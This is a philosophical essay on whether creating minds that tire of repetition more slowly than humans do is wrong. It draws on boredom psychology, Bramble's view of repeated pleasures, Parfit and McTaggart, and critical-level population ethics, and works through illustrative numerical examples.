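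These reactions are compatible. The documents may be valuable enough to justify making a mind with a somewhat dull life, and the archive may still be too quick to think so, because a mind that willingly stays without pay saves it the wages of a human clerk. A maker who profits from a mind's patience also has a reason to believe that the mind is happier than it is, and to avoid mentioning the maps.

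The strength of the case for making the mind depends on who benefits. If the documents would free innocent prisoners, the archive might have a good reason to make it even if it could not find a volunteer, but the reason is much weaker if they would only save the archivist some walking. The commenter's exception covers both cases, since it requires only that the creature be useful.

But creating a being because it will be useful is not wrong in itself. Farmers have often had children partly because they wanted help on the farm, and such a parent can still love the child, send them to school and let them leave. It would be more worrying if the parent had chosen a child who would never wonder about life beyond the farm.

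The composer may also have mixed motives. Suppose she wrote the sonata herself and made a patient listener because her friends had stopped coming to her recitals. She may be vain, but that does not shorten the being's enjoyment or narrow its interests unless it also leads her to hide the other records.

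## What boredom does for the one who feels it

Boredom may be useful in the way hunger is. People who never felt hungry would avoid some discomfort, but they might forget to eat. If boredom makes people learn, leave bad jobs or keep out of danger, a being that tires of experience more slowly could have a worse life than a human for reasons every view accepts. The composer would then have to worry about her creation even if she thought only its enjoyment mattered.

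### A preferred level of engagement

Danckert and Elpidorou think boredom signals that people are less engaged than they want to be. If they are right, a task can bore people by being too hard or too easy. In *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, Trudel, Risko and colleagues describe a simulated air traffic control task that people found most boring at the lowest and highest levels of difficulty.

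Other psychologists explain boredom as a desire for novelty, as a sense that one could be doing something better, or as a failure of attention. Danckert and Elpidorou think each of these explains only part of boredom.

The desired level depends partly on what else is around. In one experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, people sat with nothing to do but think, some in an empty room and others in a room with things they were not allowed to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle. The people with the Lego were more bored. Likewise, the composer might take more than 16 performances to tire of the sonata on a desert island, and her creation might take fewer than 32 if it could see a shelf of other records.

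The level can also shift over time. Trudel and colleagues explain this by allostasis, in which a body or mind changes the level it maintains to suit the demands it predicts. Elpidorou gives the example of high blood pressure. When the brain keeps predicting a need for vigilance, the heart and blood vessels adapt to working at high pressure, and each step makes sense even though the result is harmful. Trudel and colleagues suggest that chronically bored people may adapt in a similar way. After many failures to find anything engaging, they may come to demand more than their surroundings can offer, which makes the next failure more likely.

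If so, a designer who lowers a being's boredom threshold cannot assume that it will stay low. A few years of excellent concerts might raise it again. She could try to fix the threshold permanently, but then the being could not adjust if its circumstances changed.

A mind without boredom would still have some guidance. Frustration, fatigue and the feeling of effort also lead people to change what they are doing, and curiosity and interest lead them to continue.

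### Leaving a game with perfect scores

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people get bored when they have nothing left to learn. In the first experiment, 25 Princeton undergraduates played 24 games in which they had to predict numbers between 0 and 100. In some games, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so players could improve by working out the average. In others, the numbers were completely random. In the rest, the screen showed each number before the player had to predict it.

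Players were most bored by games that gave them the answer, less bored by random games, and least bored by games they could learn from. They tended to be less bored the more their errors shrank during a game. They also got more bored with every kind of game as the hour went on.

In the second experiment, players could quit a game and start another. Each game could last a hundred rounds, but nobody played one to the end. Players' pay depended partly on their score, and they could get a perfect score by staying in the games that displayed the answers, yet they stayed longest in the games they could learn from. A player who tired more slowly might have stayed in the games that displayed the answers and earned more.

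In a third experiment, forty students repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one of which they had seen pay out three times and the other only once. Some expected to watch an interesting video afterwards, and others expected to count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Those expecting the video found the slot machines more boring. The more bored students were also more willing to try the less familiar machine when it looked worse, but only in games with several choices left, where they could use what they learned.

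That last result fits the idea that boredom helps people explore at the right times. But the video had no bearing on which machine was better, so the students' boredom depended partly on something irrelevant. The evidence is also limited, because the groups in the third experiment had about ten students each and the link between boredom and exploration was a correlation. Geana and colleagues also report 20 participants in the second experiment but give a paired test that implies 24.

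The experiments suggest that boredom can encourage learning but somewhat reduce immediate reward. They do not show that people would have stopped exploring without boredom.

### Electric shocks and air puffs

Boredom can also make people do things that don't benefit them. In *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) reported eleven studies of people left alone with their thoughts for 6 to 15 minutes. In the best-known study, 55 undergraduates first tried a mild electric shock, and 42 of them said they would pay not to have it again. They then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that would repeat the shock, and were told to entertain themselves by thinking. Twenty-five pressed the button, one of them 190 times. Those who pressed it included 71 per cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women.

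Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found thinking so unpleasant that they preferred the shock. In *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014), Fox and colleagues replied that most participants never shocked themselves and only 17 per cent did so more than twice. Since each shock lasted a second or two, nearly everyone spent almost the whole time thinking. In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues answered that they too had expected people to enjoy their thoughts, but the data had changed their minds.

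Boredom may not have been the main reason for the shocks. The students who shocked themselves did not report significantly more boredom than the others. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four further experiments with 254 people. In the first, participants could choose weak, familiar, strong or random shocks. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most tried every kind, though someone who only wanted a distraction could have kept to the weak ones. Participants still shocked themselves when they had help thinking pleasant thoughts. Eder and colleagues think that many were curious about what the shocks would feel like.

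But boredom probably played some part. In that first experiment, people who were more bored gave themselves somewhat more shocks. Danckert and Elpidorou also cite studies in which people shocked themselves more often when experimenters had made them bored rather than sad. A being that got bored more slowly might therefore shock itself less, although if it were as curious as a human, it would probably still try the button.

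Animals show a similar interest in unpleasant things. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, compared 16 mink from bare cages with 13 that also had running water, shelves and a changing supply of toys. They predicted that apathetic animals would take little interest in anything, that animals unable to feel pleasure would take little interest in rewards, and that bored animals would be unusually interested in everything, including things they would normally avoid.

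Researchers kept mink in bare or enriched cages for about seven months, then presented them with ten stimuli, including a moving toothbrush that they liked to chase, a scented candle, the glove used to handle them and a puff of air. The mink from the bare cages approached the stimuli faster and ate more treats. They showed no less fear than the others, so they were not just bolder. These results fit boredom better than apathy. The pattern may not hold for every species, since *Bored at home?*, a review of research on laboratory rats and mice, found no clear effect of enriched cages on novelty-seeking.

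The mink's boredom did not help them much, because they could not leave, but it might have helped indirectly by showing their keepers that the cages were inadequate. Mink that grew bored more slowly would presumably show less interest in the glove and the candle, and a keeper who relied on this test could conclude that a bare cage was good enough.

### People who are seldom bored

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure boredom proneness, the tendency to get bored often and intensely. People who score high on it tend to have more depression and anxiety, drink and take drugs more, and have more trouble with gambling. Their attention also lapses more often, leading to mistakes like pouring orange juice on their cereal. Danckert and Elpidorou add that people prone to boredom were more likely to break social distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic.

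Trudel and colleagues describe no corresponding harm among people who score low on boredom. Taken at face value, the correlations suggest these people are less depressed and more attentive than average. If boredom were so useful that having less of it was dangerous, one might expect them to be doing worse.

This reassures the composer only a little, because a correlation across the whole range can look the same whether or not the few people at the very bottom are doing badly. Boredom may also be partly a result of depression or poor attention, in which case reducing it would not remove those causes.

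People can also score low on boredom for several reasons. Some find nearly everything interesting, while others may tire of things quickly but change activities as soon as their interest fades. Someone who had stopped wanting to be engaged would not be bored either, but psychologists would call this apathy. Few of these people would necessarily resemble a being that can happily listen to a sonata 32 times in a row.

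Even a good study of people who tire slowly would be weak evidence about beings far outside the human range. People slightly less sensitive to pain than average may do perfectly well, but people born unable to feel it often injure themselves without noticing. The comparison with humans may still help with the composer's creation, which tires half as fast as she does, but not with a being that could hear the sonata ten thousand times without tiring of it.

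### Does an ideal optimiser get bored?

Any agent with a goal must choose between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring others that might be better. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* considers a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks it would spend some of its resources looking for better methods, but would always use the best one it had found so far. As searching became less worthwhile, it would search less and make more paperclips, without ever getting bored.

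Suppose the machine can make 10 paperclips a day. Testing a new method takes a day, during which it makes none, and has a one in twenty chance of revealing a way to make 12 a day. On average, each test gains a tenth of a paperclip for every day that remains. The machine should therefore keep testing as long as it has more than 100 days left and hasn't found the better method. The number of times it has already used the old method makes no difference.

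Yudkowsky wonders whether people seem to grow more tolerant of repetition as they get older because they have less time left to use what they discover. But one reader in their sixties reported that their tolerance of boredom had fallen and that interesting new things had become harder to find.

Another commenter objected that the only reason the machine has no need for boredom is that it has run out of things worth exploring. While most of its options are still unexplored, an efficient machine will avoid trying the same ones repeatedly, which the commenter regarded as the main behavioural sign of boredom. On this view, boredom is "a universal instrumental value", useful to almost any agent whatever its goals.

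Yudkowsky and the commenter partly mean different things by "boredom". Yudkowsky would agree that the machine should not keep testing a method that has already failed, but he denies that it needs anything like human boredom or that it would value novelty for its own sake. The commenter thinks human boredom is at least partly a means to other ends, since people do not usually tire of food or sex, and expects that a civilization with only the useful kind of boredom would turn out well enough.

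### Getting bored when learning stops

According to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, an agent gets bored when it stops making learning progress. Geana and colleagues used this account in designing their experiments. If *e*ₙ is the size of the agent's error on its *n*th prediction, its progress is *e*ₙ₋₁ − *e*ₙ, averaged over enough predictions to reduce the effect of luck.

In the first of the three number games, the player can see each answer, so their error is 0 from the start and they make no progress. In the second, the numbers are random, and a player who always guesses 50 has an average error of about 25 and can't reduce it. If the numbers in the third follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a player might reduce their average error from 25 to about 8 by working out where the centre is, but no further. Schmidhuber's agent would be bored almost immediately by the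 first two games, and by the third once its error settled at about 8.

An agent that only disliked errors would happily watch the answers appear forever. Danckert and Elpidorou discuss a version of this problem for theories on which the brain tries to minimise its prediction errors, which seem to imply that people should find a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay in it. Schmidhuber's agent avoids this problem and also the opposite one, where an agent that only liked surprises would never leave the random game.

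His account does not match people perfectly, because it does not obviously explain why Geana and colleagues' players found the random games less boring than those with visible answers. Perhaps the players suspected a pattern and hoped to find it.

Suppose an agent chooses whatever gives it the highest total of

points + *w* × learning progress,

counting what it expects in the future as well as now. If *w* is zero, it is like Yudkowsky's machine, which learns only when learning will bring more points. If *w* is greater than zero, it will sometimes give up points to learn something it will never use. The commenter is right that both agents explore, and that both will settle on whatever earns the most points if they ever run out of things to learn. But if there is always more to learn and it stops being useful, the first agent settles down anyway and the second keeps exploring.

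The first agent needs to know how valuable new information is likely to be. The paperclip machine knew that one test in twenty would succeed, but real agents seldom know the odds so exactly. Geana and colleagues cite work in machine learning suggesting that an agent can learn better, and get more reward in the long run, if it treats very familiar options as less valuable than they are. This supports the commenter, at least for agents that cannot do the full calculation, such as humans and, presumably, the composer's creation. But a tendency to leave familiar things can be useful without being unpleasant.

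Danckert and Elpidorou ask whether robots should be able to get bored. They think boredom would make robots "less efficient workers, but more independent learners". A robot that monitors a dull process may do better without boredom, since humans doing such work tend to lose focus and make mistakes.

### What a designer could put in boredom's place

The composer can probably make up for most of what her creation would lose as a learner. Besides making it curious, she could have it track its learning progress and look for something else when the progress stops. It could then enjoy the sonata until it tired of it, without spending all its time on it. This is easier if she makes it tire more slowly than if she lowers its boredom threshold, because a being that enjoys the sonata for longer can still notice when its enjoyment runs out.

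Boredom is harder to replace when a being does not know what it is missing. Trudel and colleagues point out that bored people want something to engage them but often can't say what. Their boredom can therefore make them look for alternatives they have never heard of.

Suppose the mind that sorts documents for forty years is free to leave, but will discover the job restoring maps only if it looks around. A mind that tires at a human rate gets bored in the 17th year, looks around and leaves, while one that tires more slowly does not get bored until the 33rd. Both get about 201 units of enjoyment over the forty years, so the second gains nothing overall from tiring slowly.

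Now suppose both minds get a note in the 10th year suggesting they see what other work there is. The human-rate mind leaves at once and gets 215 units. The slower-tiring mind stays until the end of its 14th year, when the maps become more enjoyable than the documents, and gets 232, so slow tiring is an advantage again.

A neutral signal to change tasks is easier to ignore than a bad feeling. In the Lego experiment, many participants broke the rules and touched the Lego, or got up and wandered about. A mind that cared enough about finding better work might not need the unpleasantness, but its maker would have to give it that motive and make sure it lasted.

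Boredom also leads people to complain, which may alert others that something is wrong. An inspector who knew that the mind was slow to tire could ask how much it enjoyed its work and what else it could be doing, instead of whether it was bored. This would work if the inspector knew about the maps and if the archive let the mind answer freely.

A designer who knows what boredom does can therefore replace most of its functions if she wants to. The composer has no reason not to, but the archive might prefer not to send the note.

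## Whether repeated enjoyment adds value to a life

Suppose the composer has dealt with the practical problems, so her creation is curious, knows where the other records are, and will complain if something is wrong. Its extra enjoyment still comes from a sonata it has already heard. Defenders of the welfare view think these performances improve its life because it enjoys them. Yudkowsky thinks repetition adds little once the listener has stopped learning. Yudkowsky and the defenders could agree about everything the being feels and still disagree about whether the repeated performances improve its life.

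### Haydn and the oyster

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like life, barely conscious and only just pleasant. He thought it would contain more value than any human life if it lasted long enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he also judged populations by adding up the value of their members' lives, and so accepted what Parfit later called the Repugnant Conclusion. He knew some moralists would find this repugnant, but saw no reason to think they were right.

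Roger Crisp presents the comparison as a choice between two lives in a passage from *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), which BLTC Research quotes. An angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. You ask for Haydn's life. The angel then points out that Haydn will die at 77 and offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

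If each day is worth 1,000 units to Haydn and one unit to the oyster, the total value of the oyster's life exceeds that of Haydn's after 77,000 years. Many people would still choose Haydn's life. A blog post, *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, favors the oyster's, calling it better by orders of magnitude.

In a lecture on McTaggart's oyster, Kraut (2024) argues that McTaggart overlooked a difference in rank between goods. On Kraut's view, enough of the goods peculiar to human life are better than any amount of the lower goods an oyster can have. He thinks this idea fits comfortably with Plato and Aristotle. McTaggart himself held that some amount of love is worth more than any amount of any other good, because the value of other goods approaches a limit as their quantity grows. The value of the oyster's pleasure should therefore be limited too, so it is odd that he thought it outweighed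 every human life. McKerlie (2011), in *McTaggart on Love*, treats McTaggart's acceptance of a repugnant conclusion as a puzzle to be solved.

Kraut's diagnosis does not count against the composer's creation, which spends its time on a sonata, something humans value highly. The oyster's life is faint and simple as well as repetitive, and people who choose Haydn's life instead may be put off by the faintness.

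### The Century of Ecstasy and the Drab Eternity

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit compared two futures that one person could have. He called the hundred excellent years the Century of Ecstasy and the endless life of muzak and potatoes the Drab Eternity.

Parfit thought each drab day would have some value for him, but that no number of them could be as good as the Century of Ecstasy. He compared his claim with Mill's view that human pleasures differ in quality from those of pigs. Henry Sidgwick had objected that such comparisons of quality must really be comparisons of quantity. Parfit replied that this would be true only if all pleasures lay on the same scale, which he denied.

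He saw a difficulty, though. The quality of music declines fairly smoothly from Mozart through Haydn to muzak, and most people planning their own futures would give up a little of the best for much more of what is nearly as good. It is hard to accept each of these trades but reject their combined result.

Parfit stipulated that the Drab Eternity contains nothing bad, so whoever lives it must never be bored, though a human would be. Readers who imagine living it may add boredom without noticing, and then reject a life that Parfit did not describe. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, a forum post, argues more generally that people can hardly imagine a life in which nothing bad ever happens, and so mistake a charmed life for a squalid one.

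One could separate quality from repetition by changing both futures. Suppose the Century consists of the same ecstatic day repeated 36,500 times, and the Drab Eternity never repeats a tune or a dish, though none is better than muzak and potatoes. Someone who cares only about quality should choose the Century as readily as before. Many people would probably hesitate, which suggests that repetition bothers them too. Only the worry about repetition applies to a being that listens to an excellent sonata 32 times.

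### Bramble's case against pure repetition

Bramble (2016) defends hedonism in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, but argues that some pleasures add nothing to a life. He is answering the old complaint that hedonism is a philosophy for pigs, which Fred Feldman illustrated with a man called Porky. Porky spends his life enjoying sex with the pigs in his sty. He has no friends and no interesting knowledge, and he never gets hurt, lonely or bored. However long his life lasts, it does not seem to go well compared with a normal human life.

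Bramble gives two reasons. One is that pleasures like Porky's are easy to notice but may not be especially pleasurable, whereas the pleasures of love, learning and art may be greater than people can easily notice. This can't be the whole explanation, since enough small pleasures would still add up. His other reason is that Porky's pleasures soon become purely repeated, meaning they introduce "nothing qualitatively new in terms of pleasurableness" into his life. Bramble claims that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to how well a life goes as a whole.

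Chris Heathwood, another hedonist, suggested sending Porky to different farms, with new scenery, new animals and some drugs. Bramble thinks this would mostly give him new ways to have the same pleasures, because Porky does not care about the scenery or get to know the animals. By contrast, enjoying a Chopin nocturne differs from enjoying *She Loves You*, which differs from enjoying *I Am the Walrus*.

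Bramble's view seems harsh when applied to everyday life. He considers Mary, who enjoys her coffee in the same way every morning, and someone who smells a gardenia for the hundredth time and is glad to be alive. He replies that many such pleasures contain something new, such as a different café or a better trained palate. Even those that don't can relax people, cheer them up and keep them going until something new comes. So Mary has good reason to drink her coffee even on the mornings when her enjoyment adds nothing in itself to her life.

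The example of Porky gives only limited support to this, because Kraut's ranking of goods and Parfit's denial of a single scale also explain why a longer life would not help Porky, and neither implies anything about hearing a sonata again.

Pain is a bigger problem for the view that repeated pleasures add nothing to a life. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that if repeated pains don't make a life worse either, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than a life of eternal suffering. If two people have already felt every kind of pleasure and pain, and one goes on to endless bliss while the other goes on to endless torture, neither feels anything new, so on this view their lives go equally well.

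Bramble could say that repeated pains do count. But then he has to explain why pleasures and pains work differently, and his view has strange implications for how to live. Suppose Mary's coffee always gives her a slight toothache. Once the pleasure is purely repeated, every cup makes her life worse unless it helps her in some other way, even if she enjoys the coffee far more than she minds the toothache.

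The dispute also concerns whether a moment in a life has a value of its own. Bramble has argued that people have no level of well-being at a particular time. Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, replies that people talk about this constantly, for example when they say that a life started badly and got better. He contrasts Bramble's view with an additive one, on which the value of a life is the sum of the basic goods and bads within it. If the 30th performance feels exactly like the first, the listener seems to be doing just as well during it, and it should count for just as much. Bramble has to say that its value depends on what else has happened in her life.

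### What counts as a repetition

Bramble's test is whether the pleasure is repeated, so knowing that the pianist played the same notes isn't enough. A listener may find a new pleasure in a recording she knows well, and Bramble thinks great works tend to reward people who return to them. A cough during the slow movement makes a performance different, but it probably doesn't change the pleasure.

Value would be too easy to manufacture if each being could decide for itself which experiences count as the same. Yudkowsky's aliens, who think their game is new whenever the pixels change shade, would count as having very varied lives. A designer could even make a mind that counted every performance as a new piece because it had a new date. The same rule would undervalue the life of a mind that thought all piano music was the same. After its first nocturne, later pieces would add no value, however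 differently it enjoyed them.

Bramble can say that such minds are mistaken, since he thinks people often misjudge their own experience. He quotes Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator whose whine people stop noticing until it falls silent and they realize it has been spoiling their day. If people can overlook an unpleasant noise, a listener can presumably overlook a small new pleasure in the 20th performance, or believe in one that isn't there.

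But a being's standard of sameness can also change what it feels. The people in Redden's experiment enjoyed their jelly beans for longer when he drew their attention to the flavours. Bramble should count two pleasures if the composer's creation feels different pleasures because it hears the two pianists as playing two pieces, but not if it only gives the performances different names.

Suppose a man with severe amnesia wakes every morning to the same view of the sea and is delighted by it, and as far as he can tell, he has never seen it before. If each morning feels exactly the same, the test has the uncomfortable implication that only the first improves his life. A man with a good memory might do better, because his pleasure would change as the view became familiar.

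It is also unclear how different two pleasures must be for the second to add value. If any difference is enough, almost no pleasure is a repetition. If only large differences count, hearing a second nocturne may add nothing to hearing the first. Wherever the line falls, a pleasure just short of it will add nothing, while a very similar one just past it will add its full value. It seems more natural to say that the more of a pleasure is new, the more value it adds.

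### Exact duplicates

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are two experiences or only one when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly on moral grounds. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. Bostrom finds this far-fetched. He adds that the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every possible experience would exist whatever anyone did. Your own brain could also start or stop producing experience from one minute to the next, depending on what brains in distant galaxies had already felt.

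These are good reasons to think that when a being hears the sonata 32 times, it has 32 experiences, even if they are exactly alike. They don't prove that each is worth as much as the first. Bramble can agree that there are 32 experiences and still deny that the last 31 improve the being's life. Bostrom's copied brain also differs from a repeated pleasure, since the copy may be a second victim.

But his example of an infinite universe does limit the claim that repeated pleasures add nothing. If a pleasure counted only the first time anyone anywhere felt it, nobody in such a universe could make the world better by pleasing anyone. Bramble avoids this problem because he asks only whether a pleasure is new to the person's own life, so a pleasure that one person has already had can count in full for another. On his view, if one listener hears the sonata 32 times with exactly the same pleasure,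 only the first performance counts, but if 32 short-lived copies of that listener hear it once each, every performance counts. A designer who combined Bramble's claim with the total view would therefore have reason to replace the listener after each performance, although the music and the enjoyment would be the same.

### Counting 32 performances

Suppose the composer makes another listener, which hears the sonata 32 times with undiminished attention and gets 10 units of enjoyment each time. The composer's own enjoyment falls by 10 per cent with each repetition, so after hearing it 16 times, she switches to an equally good quartet and hears that 16 times. There are at least three ways to calculate how much value their enjoyment adds to each of their lives.

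One way to value repeated enjoyment is to count all of it in full. Another is to count each repetition for less than the one before, say 10 per cent less, even if the listener enjoys it just as much. This discount is separate from any fall in enjoyment, so the composer's repetitions lose value both because she enjoys them less and because they are repetitions. The last is to count only the first performance of each piece, as Bramble's claim implies if the later ones bring no new pleasure.

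| How repetitions count | Steady listener, 32 performances | The composer's first creation, 32 performances | Composer, 16 of each piece | Composer, 16 and then silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 320 | 161 | 163 | 81 |
| At a falling rate | 97 | 69 | 102 | 51 |
| Only once | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

If repetitions count in full, the steady listener does nearly twice as well as the composer, entirely because it enjoys each performance more on average. If the composer had also enjoyed every performance at 10, they would have tied at 320, and her change of music would have made no difference.

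If only the first time someone hears a piece counts, she does twice as well as the steady listener, and she would do even better by hearing 32 pieces once each. If she had no other quartet to move on to, she and both her creations would do equally well.

Under the falling rate, the listener who moves on has a slightly higher total, but if each repetition lost 8 per cent of its value instead of 10, the steady listener would have the higher total, by 116 to 111. Nobody knows how to measure the right discount, so someone who favours a falling rate can't say in general whether a being that never tires of the sonata has a better life than one that moves on.

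A falling rate does limit the total value, however. At a 10 per cent discount, the sonata can never be worth more than 100 units to the steady listener, even if it listens forever. This would also explain, without Parfit's claim about quality, why a repetitive Drab Eternity could be worth less than the Century, but the explanation would not apply if the muzak were new every day.

The results change again if the sonata offers a new pleasure worth 10 units at each of the first 25 performances and nothing new after that. By Bramble's test, a listener who stays for all 32 gets 250 units, whereas one who leaves after 16 gets 160. The first listener is better off unless the other goes on to something equally rich.

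### Which rule each view needs

The welfare view most naturally gives a repeated enjoyment the same value as an equal enjoyment that is new. Its defenders could instead accept that each repetition adds less value than the last, even when it is enjoyed as much. Tiring more slowly would then add less value to the being's life than its enjoyment suggests, and someone with more varied enjoyments might have a better life. If repetitions add no value, the being gains only by spending less time bored, and even that is a gain only if repeated boredom counts as bad.

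Yudkowsky can't count every repetition in full and also say that a future spent replaying one excellent experience would be nearly worthless, unless he thinks the lack of novelty is bad enough to cancel out an enormous amount of enjoyment. Otherwise, he needs repetitions to eventually stop adding value. A discount that grew as the listener stopped learning would suit him better than Bramble's test, because a pleasure can be new without teaching anyone anything.

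Williams's view requires repetitions to keep some of their value but not all of it. If they keep all of it, a bored listener has not detected any loss in the sonata's value beyond the fall in her own enjoyment. If they keep none, the composer gets bored 15 performances after repetition stops adding value. Bramble suggests, admittedly as pure speculation, that people lose interest partly because they sense that fewer new pleasures remain. That would fit Williams's view well if new pleasures dwindled gradually.

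How we count repeated pleasures matters to the maker's defence, which relies on the servant's life being worth living, but not to the objections to controlling a willing servant. The archive's most patient worker gets about 292 units of enjoyment from forty years of sorting. If repeated pleasures add nothing, most of those years are worth almost nothing, and if its occasional headaches still count every time, its life may contain more bad than good. It seems wrong to tell a worker who has enjoyed nearly every day that its life was not worth living, which is a reason to doubt this way of counting.

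### Breakfasts and marriages

If repeated pleasures count in full, a man's 10,000th bowl of porridge is as good for him as his first, provided he enjoys it as much. This seems obviously right, but people who hold this view also have to address the case of Haydn and the oyster. If repetition never reduces a pleasure's value, an oyster's mild pleasure can outweigh all the value in Haydn's life by lasting long enough.

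If each repetition of a pleasure were worth just one per cent less than the last, a daily bowl of porridge would lose 99 per cent of its value in about fifteen months, even if the man enjoyed it as much as ever. Avoiding this result would require the value to recover between helpings, as enjoyment often does. Such recovery would suit the pleasures Fischer calls repeatable, but it would also let the composer's creation regain the full value of the sonata by waiting a while.

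Bramble describes purely repeated pleasures as "a sort of oil for our joints". If repetitions add nothing, porridge soon has only that value. Perhaps people can accept this about porridge, but it is harder to accept about love. Bramble points out that friendships and marriages deepen and change, so many of their pleasures are new. But a couple who have been together for fifty years may spend their evenings in much the same way, with similar contentment, and not want their relationship to deepen. A widow who wants one more of those evenings isn't hoping to feel something new. If another evening would have been good for her in itself, repeated enjoyment can add value to a life, and the composer's creation may gain something from the sonata even after it stops finding anything new in it.

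## Whether a small change in boredom can make creation wrong

If repeated enjoyment adds some value to a life, but less than discovery does, a fun theorist can still hold that a being's life gets worse the more slowly it tires of experience. The commenter's limit requires the stronger claim that creating a being who is *x*% less easily bored than the median human is worthwhile, but creating one who is *x*+1% less easily bored is bad.

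It is hard to see how a small difference in how easily a being gets bored could make creating it wrong. Suppose the median human, like the composer, loses 10 per cent of her enjoyment of the sonata with each performance. A being 49 per cent less easily bored loses 5.1 per cent and can hear it 31 times. A being 51 per cent less easily bored loses 4.9 per cent and can hear it 33 times. Someone who thinks it is good to create the first being and bad to create the second has to explain why two more performances make the difference.

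### A sudden drop

A small change in how a mind works can make a large difference to its life. Suppose two beings always choose whatever they would enjoy most, and that unfamiliar quartets give them 5 units of enjoyment each. Their enjoyment of the sonata starts at 10 units and falls towards 4.95 for the first being and 5.05 for the second. If each performance removes 5 per cent of the gap between the present level and the final one, the first being turns to the quartets after 90 performances. The second listens to the sonata for the rest of its life, although its final level of enjoyment is only two per cent higher.

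Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the second life is much worse. But this drop can happen at different distances from the human median. If somebody wrote quartets worth 6 units, both beings would leave the sonata, and if the designer made the second being curious, it might leave even without them. There may be many such drops, in different places for different minds, so a single *x* could not mark them all.

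### A life below the critical level

The value of a life might instead decline smoothly as a being becomes less easily bored. Suppose a median human life is worth 200 units to the person who lives it, and each percentage point by which a being is less easily bored lowers its life's value by 1.5 units. A being *s* per cent less easily bored then has a life worth 200 − 1.5*s*. Even a being that never tired of anything would have a life worth 50 units, with far more good in it than bad.

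A defender of the welfare view would reject these numbers, because tiring more slowly often leaves a being's enjoyment unchanged or raises it. A fun theorist could accept them only on one side of the median. If extended to the other side, the formula assigns a value of 275 to the life of a being 50 per cent more easily bored than humans, but Yudkowsky thought restless aliens would give up games before they got good at them.

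On the total view, creating any of the slower-tiring beings makes the world better, because all their lives are worth living. The fun theorist can call some of these creations bad by adding a critical level, which a life must exceed for its creation to improve the world. A new life then adds its value minus the critical level. The table uses a critical level of 125, and its last column shows the results for a range from 100 to 150 instead.

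| Less easily bored by | Value of the life | Added, with a critical level of 125 | With a critical range of 100 to 150, creation makes the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | +75 | better |
| 33% | 150.5 | +25.5 | better |
| 34% | 149 | +24 | neither better nor worse |
| 49% | 126.5 | +1.5 | neither better nor worse |
| 51% | 123.5 | −1.5 | neither better nor worse |
| 66% | 101 | −24 | neither better nor worse |
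| 67% | 99.5 | −25.5 | worse |
| 100% | 50 | −75 | worse |

With the single level, making a being at 49 per cent improves the world and making one at 51 per cent does not. The composer's creation, which tires half as fast as she does, falls exactly on the line. The lives themselves do not change abruptly there, since a being at 51 per cent has only 3 units less than one at 49, the same as the difference between 9 and 11. Creation becomes bad at 51 per cent only in the sense that its value falls slightly below zero.

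The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defended a critical level above zero because it avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If lives barely worth living fall below the level, adding more of them makes things worse. But Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that the same feature leads to what he called the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than people whose lives are good for them.

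Suppose the composer could make 100 beings at 51 per cent. Each would have a life worth 123.5, so making them would change the value of the world by 100 × (123.5 − 125), or −150. She could instead make one being whose life contained slightly more bad than good, with a value of −1. This would change the value of the world by −1 − 125, or −126. If only the value of the outcome matters, she ought to prefer making the one unhappy being to making the hundred happy ones.

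The example would still work if the unhappy being's life were very bad. A million lives of torture, worth −1,000 each, would subtract 1,125 million units. Just over 750 million beings at 51 per cent would subtract more, even though each would enjoy its life.

Arrhenius points out another odd result. Ten beings at 60 per cent have lives worth 110 each and subtract 150 units in all. Thirty beings at 54 per cent have lives worth 119 each and subtract 180. The larger group therefore ranks lower, although every being in it is better off than anyone in the smaller group and has more of the novelty that fun theorists value.

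Lowering the critical level to zero would remove these results, but then no being on the scale would be bad to create, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations by well-being alone can meet three modest conditions and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion and a preference for some unequal populations over equal ones with higher average well-being. So nearly everyone, including the fun theorist, has to accept some unwelcome result. But preferring an unhappy being to a hundred happy ones is a lot to accept for the sake of a limit on patience.

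### Error bars as a critical range

A critical level of exactly 125 also looks arbitrary. The philosopher John Broome made this objection in 1992, arguing that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. According to *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025), Blackorby and Donaldson replied by replacing the level with an interval. *Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) developed the idea into a family of rankings that leave some populations of different sizes unranked.

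With a range from 100 to 150, creating a being makes the world better if its life is above 150, worse if it is below 100, and neither better nor worse if it falls between them. On the numbers above, the middle case occurs between about 33 and 67 per cent. The composer's creation is now in the middle of that band instead of on the boundary between better and worse.

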